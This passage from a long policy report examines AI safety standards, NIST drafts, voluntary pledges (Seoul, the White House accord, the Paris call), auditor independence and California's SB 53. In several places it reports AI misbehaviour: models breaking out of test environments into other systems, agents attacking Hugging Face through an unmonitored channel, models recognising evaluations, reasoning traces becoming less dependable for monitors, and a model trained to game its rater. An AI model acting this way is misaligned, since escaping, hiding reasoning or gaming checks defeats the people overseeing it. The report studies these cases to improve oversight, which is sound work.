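|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 36 months | 9 doublings, 512 times | 7.2 doublings, 147 times | 5.1 doublings, 35 times |
| Guidance, 24 months | 6 doublings, 64 times | 4.8 doublings, 28 times | 3.4 doublings, 11 times |
| October practices, about 3 months | 0.8 doublings, 1.7 times | 0.6 doublings, 1.6 times | 0.5 doublings, 1.4 times |

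If models could handle 16-hour tasks when work on a standard began, then by the time it was published they could handle tasks of about four working years at the fastest doubling rate, or a little over three months of full-time work at the slowest. A test designed for 16-hour tasks would be too easy in either case.

The trend is uncertain at its upper end, where it matters most. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes METR's estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, so the uncertainty in this estimate equals about 11 months of progress. METR added that the result was at the limit of what its tasks could measure. The result also depends on the required success rate: according to a commenter whom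 Mowshowitz quotes, the same model managed less than four hours at 80% instead of 50%.

Task length is also only a proxy for risk, and a model that can work 512 times longer isn't 512 times more dangerous. Task length tracks risk fairly closely for cyber attacks, which are themselves long software tasks, but much less closely for biological weapons, because a novice still has to do the laboratory work.

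Not every part of a text becomes outdated at this rate. NIST's definition of a control incident will probably still make sense when agents can work unaided for a month, but a test on a simulated network with 32 steps stops being informative as soon as most models can complete it. The calculation is therefore mainly a reason not to put particular tests into a document that takes three years to write.

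The spread of downloadable models sets a more practical deadline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can remove the models' safeguards fairly easily. A practice that depends on developers controlling access to a new ability therefore has at most about a year to take effect, and 24-month guidance would come too late.

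The October practices look fast partly because NIST started early and had material to build on. Publication came 155 days after the May workshop, or about 1.3 doublings (growth of 2.4 times). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They also took feedback from a single task group. A 90-day public consultation would have nearly doubled the time between the attack and the practices. The two halves of the Forum's claim are therefore in tension here, because consulting more people makes it harder to keep up with the science.

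### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is using "zero drafts", a pilot project that began in March 2025, to try to produce AI standards quickly while drawing on the expertise of many people who don't normally work on standards. NIST says that people kept raising both needs and that the two are difficult to meet together. Standards committees usually write a text themselves after accepting a proposal. In the pilot, NIST does much of the writing beforehand. It chooses a topic with public input, publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a full draft, revises it and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. Small organisations can comment by email without sitting on a committee.

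NIST gives up control of the zero draft once it hands it to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in ISO's joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Either committee can reject or rewrite it. NIST does not expect to maintain the document afterwards, so later revisions will go through the ordinary process even if the zero draft speeds up the first edition.

The time saved is also uncertain. NIST took 16 months to produce its first full draft, though an ordinary proposal would have taken some of that time too. If a formal process normally takes 36 months, starting from a prepared text would have to shorten it to less than 20 months to save time overall.

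That first draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers what developers should publish about their data sets and models. NIST had considered including whole AI systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) narrowed the scope that September. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz left systems for later because documentation practices at that level are less mature, so their templates do not cover the filters that check a model's answers before users see them. A developer could follow the standard exactly without telling the public about some of its main safeguards against misuse.

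NIST faced the same problem with its other topic, testing. In July 2025, NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposed a standard that would define terms and help organisations choose an approach, but would put most individual methods in an appendix or leave them out, because the field was changing too fast for anything more specific. Yet NIST's webinar slides from March 2026, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), listed testing methods and metrics among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. Both judgments could be right about different methods. Researchers have a good understanding of how to count a classifier's mistakes on images, but not of how to test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

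The Frontier Model Forum (2025) made a similar distinction in its 12 September comment on the outline. It compared frontier models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Such a program takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so its developers know in advance what could go wrong, but developers of a general-purpose model cannot list everything it might do. The Forum therefore asked NIST for separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose models, in an appendix that would extend existing ISO standards instead of replacing them.

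The Forum is right that one procedure will not suit both kinds of model. But it wanted NIST to draw on the methods in the Forum's technical reports, one of which, from April 2025, the Forum had described as a snapshot of current practice. A standard containing that snapshot and published in 2029 would describe practice from four years earlier. NIST could avoid this by publishing the appendix separately and revising it on its own schedule.

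The Forum also repeated three of its requests from 2024, about marginal risk, expert involvement, and the difference between models and systems. NIST had acted on all three in AI 800-1 but had never finished that document. On marginal risk, the Forum again asked for more explanation, but its only suggestion for the baseline was to include tools that don't use AI.

In Richards's *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (2025), sent the same day as the Forum's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked NIST to expand the testing standard. It wanted adversarial testing moved from the appendix to the core of the text, and more on agents, continuous monitoring after release, and a common scale for the severity of problems. Shared severity levels would improve consistency, since two companies can find the same flaw and disagree about whether it is urgent.

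A month later, however, in the Chamber's comments on the documentation outline, Richards (2025) asked NIST to use less prescriptive language and to drop the fields for a model's size, algorithm types and training settings. He argued that these details could be sensitive. The two letters are consistent if the Chamber welcomes detailed advice on what companies do internally but not on what they disclose.

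NIST has not announced that either draft has reached a standards body. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST says the next revision may be final. The testing standard was still an outline when NIST updated the project's page on 30 July, a year after the outline first appeared.

Meanwhile, NIST has been issuing testing guidance outside the project. Early in 2026 it sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it acknowledges that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". The November draft on uplift followed, and it addresses a question close to the Forum's concern about marginal risk. Developers may therefore get much of the separate guidance the Forum wanted from a series of NIST documents, years before any standard covers the subject.

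This helps developers but makes taking part more work. Comment periods on NIST drafts about documentation, evaluation, attacks on AI systems and uplift end between mid-September 2026 and late February 2027. A large developer can assign a specialist to each draft, but a small consumer group will probably have to choose which ones to comment on.

### Rules about results and rules about steps

NIST could also make a text last longer by changing the kind of rule it contains. An outcome-based rule states the result a developer must achieve, for instance that a novice cannot get useful help with a biological weapon from the model. A step-by-step rule lists the actions the developer must take, such as running a particular set of 500 known attacks against the model every month.

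The outcome-based rule will still make sense after new attacks appear, but an inspector needs expertise and a lot of evidence to judge whether the developer has met it. The inspector can check the 500-attack rule by reading a log, but those attacks become less informative every month as attackers invent new ones and developers train their models to resist the old ones.

British safety regulation has long relied on outcomes. Companies in a growing number of industries have written safety cases since the nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and backs each reason with evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a proposal to turn safety cases for frontier AI into fixed standards. "Hard standards are rigid and static",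 they write, whereas a company should keep revising its safety case from the start of development until it retires the system. The company then has to change its argument for a specific product when new evidence appears, even if the general rule stays the same.

The weakness of this method is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes an argument to justify what it already wanted to do and a regulator approves the document without testing it. Feakins and colleagues think work on frontier AI could have the same problem, since much of it focuses on whether tests found a problem just before release and pays little attention to the earlier decisions that made the model safe or unsafe. Their criticism is persuasive, but it also shows how much an outcome-based rule depends on the person who reviews the argument, and few people outside the companies could review one for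 a frontier model.

Auditors can verify only some of NIST's October practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies tell operators to use each server once and then discard it, which an auditor could confirm in an afternoon. The practices also call for leaders to be satisfied with the risk, but an auditor could only check for a signature.

In another draft, NIST moves further towards outcomes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The method may stay useful for years, but two developers who follow it could produce results that nobody can compare.

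A document that sets out shared practice can keep the parts likely to change separate from the rest. Amironesei and Dunietz provide for "profiles", which extend their basic templates and the requirements attached to them. A similar arrangement for testing could put the required result in a standard that changes every few years, and the current tests in a profile that expires after six months unless someone renews it. When a test changed, developers could run the old and new versions side by side once, so that earlier results remained comparable.

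### When written reasoning became less dependable

Developers came to rely on chain-of-thought monitors, which OpenAI hoped to improve on with its proposal for common limits. Monitoring a model's written reasoning takes few resources and gives investigators something to examine after an incident. But it works only as long as that reasoning reflects what leads to the model's actions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring.

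Researchers had some warning in July, when Bengio and colleagues listed keeping this reasoning honest and readable as a research priority. They evidently did not consider the matter settled. But a practice can spread because it works now, well before anyone knows how long it will keep working.

The effect on a written rule depends on whether the rule requires a method or a result. Suppose a monitor that reads models' reasoning catches 95 of 100 violations that testers have planted. A year later, newer models reveal less in their reasoning, and the monitor catches 70. A developer whose rule is to have a monitor read all reasoning still complies, but one whose rule is to catch at least 90 of 100 does not and has to add another method, such as watching what the agent does on the network. Testing under the second rule shows when the monitor is no longer good enough, at least if the planted violations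 resemble real ones.

That condition is becoming harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues describe an outside evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model frequently wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions. Apollo knew about the problem because the model wrote down its suspicion. If models still recognise tests but stop writing this down, evaluators will no longer have that warning that their results are unreliable.

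OpenAI's finding also shows how the revision cycle can break down between gathering a finding and changing the text. Two months after OpenAI published it, NIST's report on the May workshop presented "reasoning-layer telemetry", records of what happens inside an AI system's reasoning process, as a technical priority, according to ExecutiveGov. Workshop participants had given this advice four months before OpenAI's report. The advice may still be sound, since incomplete records are better than none, but a company acting on it in November would need to know what had changed since May.

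### What experts agreed on in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to keep experts' views up to date across countries and companies. The organisers published the first version in 2025. For the second, the writers combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent research agendas, then sent a draft to a steering committee and to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The writers revised the text over several rounds of written and spoken comments and published it in July.

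This process brought American and Chinese developers together on a larger scale than any other described so far. The steering committee included the head of the Frontier Model Forum and several leading Chinese scientists. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from government bodies in Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea.

They could agree partly because the subject was research. Bengio and colleagues describe much safety research as an area of mutual interest, like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. They write that agreeing on where research effort should go puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. Of the two games described earlier, a shared research agenda is much closer to coordination than to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company loses no sales by agreeing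 that a problem deserves study.

Agreement on practice requires more than agreement on research priorities. For biological risks, the participants gave priority to uplift studies and to practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They did not choose a threshold, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both endorse the priority while keeping the different definitions in their frameworks. Calling something a research priority usually means that nobody has a satisfactory answer yet. The drafting method also favours agreement, since writers looking for broad consensus tend to leave out what participants disputed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limits, calling the text "not a policy document".

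A companion report on AI agents is closer to practice. It draws on information from developers to set out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs, being able to interrupt it, and keeping records that others can audit. The report found that some principles already have well-established tools, while practices for groups of interacting agents are still being researched. The agencies behind the October practices also recommended minimal access and ways to shut an agent down. The overlap is encouraging but is weak evidence that the Consensus influenced the agencies, because computer security specialists have recommended minimal access for decades.

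Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature, but a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove limit protection.

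## Joint pledges and outside checks on them

Instead of passing a law, a government can ask developers to sign a joint pledge to use existing methods. It invites the companies to a summit or meeting, where they publicly sign the same text. Nobody can fine a company for breaking such a pledge, so bad publicity is usually the only sanction.

A developer suffers bad publicity only for the breaches that outsiders notice. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gained 1 unit by skipping a costly safeguard. If it would lose 3 units in customers and recruits when exposed, it benefits from keeping its pledge only when outsiders notice more than one in three breaches. A pledge therefore has to be precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, and someone needs enough access to look for one.

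### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

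Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, the framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

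However, each company sets its own thresholds and consults its home government only "as appropriate". Two signatories could both fully keep this promise and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. When the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government. Two years later, the experts who met in Singapore still listed practical thresholds as a research priority.

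Companies may also change their approach to any of the eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to deploy, as long as they explain the change publicly. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 no longer includes a general promise to pause unilaterally, while the Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. But Anthropic published its reasons at length, so it can argue that it kept to the text. By the same reading, Google DeepMind and xAI complied less well in 2025, because they gave no clear reason for their changes, though these were much smaller. A footnote to the commitments also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and Google DeepMind's new wording made that harder.

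The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Ten of the 16 companies were among the twelve whose frameworks SaferAI's researchers scored. The other two on that list, NVIDIA and Magic, signed later. METR (2025) noted in March of that year that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the commitments. The remaining four, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, appear in neither count. So between 63% and 75% of the original signatories published a framework, depending on whether IBM's and Samsung's documents qualify.

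The deadline seems to have had an effect. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, and several frameworks appeared in the weeks around the French summit. Publicity was less effective at getting companies to finish their frameworks. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the date had passed, but xAI didn't publish the final version until August.

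### The White House accord

The next large American pledge came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. That summer, several companies' models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Three of the six companies had disclosed such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

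The accord has four points, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and ensures that they don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
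3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies will also meet to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also leaves open what auditors must test. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could still bring a case against a company that falsely claims to have hired an independent auditor. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

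Two months later, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own.

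Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" but has no standard for judging whether they are adequate. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of an agent's attempts to leave its test network. If the auditor confirms that it catches 60%, the audit has found no fault with the monitor, even though four in ten attempts succeed.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Developers who signed promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, have ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*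 (2026).

Other promises deal more directly with consistency. Governments, developers and researchers would set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, covering cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Governments would also open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

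Six states signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four civil society organisations, including SaferAI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) contains the full list, which the Canadian prime minister's office released. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, which is not on the official list.

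In a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone". But while the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part, their governments did not appear among the signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the EU, which sets common rules for its member states, had no official representative there. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign either. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, a position that is hard to reconcile with a common framework.

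Governments had asked for more in an earlier statement written without the companies. On 22 September, Singapore's prime minister and more than 20 other leaders backed that statement, which was started by Norway and Finland and called for mandatory testing before release. It also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Seven weeks later, Norway, Finland and Canada signed the Paris call, under which testing is voluntary. The governments probably gave up the word "mandatory" to get the companies to sign.

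### One duty, three wordings

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts. Google, Meta and xAI signed in Seoul and at the White House but not in Paris, while Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral AI signed in Seoul and Paris but not at the White House. No Chinese developer signed either of the 2026 texts. A customer comparing Google with Microsoft would therefore be comparing promises that differ in both content and precision.

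| Duty | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Hire an auditor to check the controls | Let qualified experts evaluate models |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy above one's own thresholds | Fix problems; no stopping point | Be able to interrupt a model |
| Publishing | A framework, and how the company carries it out | Reports go to a board committee | Non-sensitive results in a standard format |
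| Incidents | Work toward sharing information | Fix what the controls find | Strengthen warnings and reports of serious incidents |
| Deadline | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |

A developer might test a new model itself and release it without consulting any outsider. Under the Seoul text, it could say that outside evaluation was not appropriate in this case, although it had also affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice. Under the White House accord, it would clearly be in breach from January 2027 if it had no auditor. If it had one, the release would comply, because the auditor examines controls and need not test each model. Under the Paris call, the developer would break its promise only if qualified experts had asked to evaluate the model and it had refused.

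The White House wording is the easiest to enforce through publicity, because a journalist can ask in January who the auditor is. It also requires the least knowledge about the model. The Paris wording comes closest to requiring the comparable, public results that consistency depends on, but it sets no deadline, so a company can postpone compliance indefinitely.

### Scoring companies against their promises

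The best study of whether companies keep such pledges examines an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, report on capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The Seoul text repeats all eight almost word for word as best practices.

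In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring rubric for each commitment and used it to score the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. If the eight commitments count equally, the companies averaged a little under 60% on the other seven.

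A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point, though its actual security may be good. Companies have a fair reason to keep quiet about their defences, since the details could help a thief. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell a company with excellent security from one with none, so public scrutiny cannot enforce this promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. For weights, a trusted assessor could inspect the defences and publish only a grade.

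Since that study, the commitment has become law for some companies and has weakened for others. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to keep those models secure. In the United States, none of the four points of the 2026 accord mentions theft of weights, although five of its six signatories had made the 2023 commitment. Anthropic moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

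Promises of access also have a mixed record. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute the agreed access by late April 2024. By the end of that year, however, the British and American institutes had published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

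In another case, the breach was visible, but the sanction still had little force. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, when the model had been on the market for five months, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An outside assessor might be able to check practices inside a company that publicity does not reveal. The White House accord leaves each company to find and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason not to upset the company.

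Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of auditor independence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

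The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because companies could easily pay into a pool, but repeat measurements would be harder to arrange. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again, whereas a second evaluation of a frontier model may take weeks of specialist work that few organisations can do. Random assignment also achieves less if only three or four assessors are qualified and most already work for the companies in other ways. An industry body that certifies auditors, such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan, would not solve this problem if companies could still choose among the auditors it certified.

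In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a positive step toward self-regulation in many ways, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. The most urgent seems to be who the auditor will be, since the companies have to choose one this month.

### What the assessor may see

An assessor who can only send questions to a finished product learns mainly how well its filters work. The assessor needs a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that access to the weights allows stronger tests, such as briefly retraining the model to see whether a hidden ability appears. With internal documents, the assessor can check whether the company followed its own framework.

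Marks and colleagues tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, getting high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Only one team had such limited access, so its failure may have been bad luck, though one would expect less access to make the problem harder to find.

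Time and computing power limit an assessor too. Suppose an agent breaks out of its task once in 2,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

If a model breaks out in about 1 of every 2,000 runs, an assessor who does 300 runs has a 14% chance of seeing a breakout, and one who does 6,000 has a 95% chance. Both could truthfully report how many breakouts they saw, but a reader who didn't know the number of runs would take the first assessor's report of none as good news.

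In their September statement, world leaders asked for "sufficient" access without defining it, and the Paris call, as reported, leaves the terms to be settled. A common minimum might include an unprotected version of the model and a set number of runs and weeks. At the signing of the accord, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, even though the accord's third point depends on outsiders doing so.

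### When two assessors disagree

Outside assessment makes developers' practices consistent only if different assessors reach the same result on the same model. Otherwise, a difference between two companies' reports may reflect only which assessor each company hired.

Suppose a threshold applies once a model completes a cyber attack in 20% of attempts. One assessor stops each attempt after 10 million tokens and measures 12%, which is below the threshold. Another tests the same model with a limit of 100 million tokens and measures 31%, well above it. A company that knows these limits will prefer the first assessor. Assessors' honest errors also help a company that can choose among their reports. If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, a company that consults three and publishes the most favourable report has a 49% chance of getting such a model passed (1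 − 0.8³).

Counting how often assessors agree can be misleading, because most models pass. Imagine two assessors who each examine the same 100 models, and each pass 90. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 86 models, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The second assessor failed only three of the ten models that the first one failed, so the 86% agreement rate would be misleadingly reassuring on its own.

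Assessors can also agree because they make the same mistake. Giving them some models with planted flaws, as in the experiment with the hidden goal, and publishing how many flaws each assessor finds would address this. The public repository promised in Paris could hold these results, and it would be far more useful if governments paid for a second assessment of a few models each year. Standard formats alone would only make it easier to see that two reports differ.

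### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a more intrusive kind of check, in which companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The evaluators could then verify whether a company follows its safety practices and report misbehaviour by its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others, and Altman said that month that OpenAI would match it.

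An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a visiting auditor misses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and METR investigated only afterwards. An evaluator working on site with access to OpenAI's systems might have noticed the unauthorised message board while the agents were using it, or at least asked why nobody was monitoring it. An evaluator who stays for months also learns which internal warnings managers tend to ignore. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before the attack.

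Evaluators who work closely with a developer's staff may start to think like them. American nuclear regulators have faced this risk for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs its own resident inspectors, keeps at least two at each power plant, and generally moves them on after seven years at most. The inspectors work beside the plant's operators, but their careers depend on the commission. By contrast, an evaluator invited by Anthropic could lose access if Anthropic withdrew the invitation.

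As of early December, it was still unclear who the evaluators at the two companies would be, who would pay them, and what they could publish without the company's consent. The question of consent matters most, because if an evaluator needs permission to report a breach, outsiders will learn of it only when the company wants them to, and having an evaluator there hardly raises the chance of exposure. Placing people from the same organisation at both companies would also help consistency, since that organisation could compare how each handles the same kind of incident. This would require strict rules about trade secrets because the two companies are close competitors.

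### Do pledges hold up laws?

Many critics see pledges as a way of avoiding rules. After the French summit of February 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called vague pledges a step backwards. He argued in the Deccan Herald that the summit should have turned the earlier commitments into requirements to test systems and share the results. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to anything in the Paris call, but told Global News that such promises never work without regulators to follow up on them.

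When the Seoul commitments appeared, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, according to the UK government. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies.

Events in Europe and California support the second group's view. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement, so the pledge can't have delayed the Act. The drafters of the EU code could build on the frameworks companies had written in the meantime. California's SB 53, signed 16 months after Seoul, legally required large developers to publish a framework.

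The critics have a better case in Washington. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Congress was already deadlocked before the accord, though, so the accord may have been used to excuse inaction without causing it. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but they did not say what would make it sensible. A company that has hired its own auditor and written internal standards will probably ask legislators to codify those.

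## Laws that refer to shared practice

A year before companies signed the White House accord, California had written part of their existing practice into law. Legislators can rarely write a sound test for biological risk, and any test they did write would soon be out of date. But they can order developers to publish and follow a safety framework, require them to explain how they use existing standards, accept compliance with another authority's rules, or bring in auditors. Each option makes the law depend on practice that someone else develops.

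### A framework that binds the company that wrote it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

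These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased model weights, and risks from a company's internal use of its own models. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A large developer that weakened its commitments without a clear explanation, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, would now risk a fine, although the law does not require the justification to be good.

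The duty to comply lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary. A large developer that departs from its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies to missing documents and to materially false statements about compliance, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside involvement, by the time it releases a new model. By contrast, Google published the safety details of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release in 2025.

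Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that misses a monthly test breaks the law if it committed to testing every month, but not if it committed to testing "as appropriate." Anthropic and OpenAI keep the documents the law requires separate from their main voluntary policies, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may be harder to enforce under SB 53.

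The state's fines are small for companies of this size. If holding a model back for two weeks would cost a developer $50 million, the maximum fines would exceed that cost only if a court found more than 50 violations. If the state caught only half of all violations, the developer would have to commit more than 100. By comparison, the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

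Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. To satisfy opponents, the legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's analysis also shows that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

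### Common definitions, separate methods

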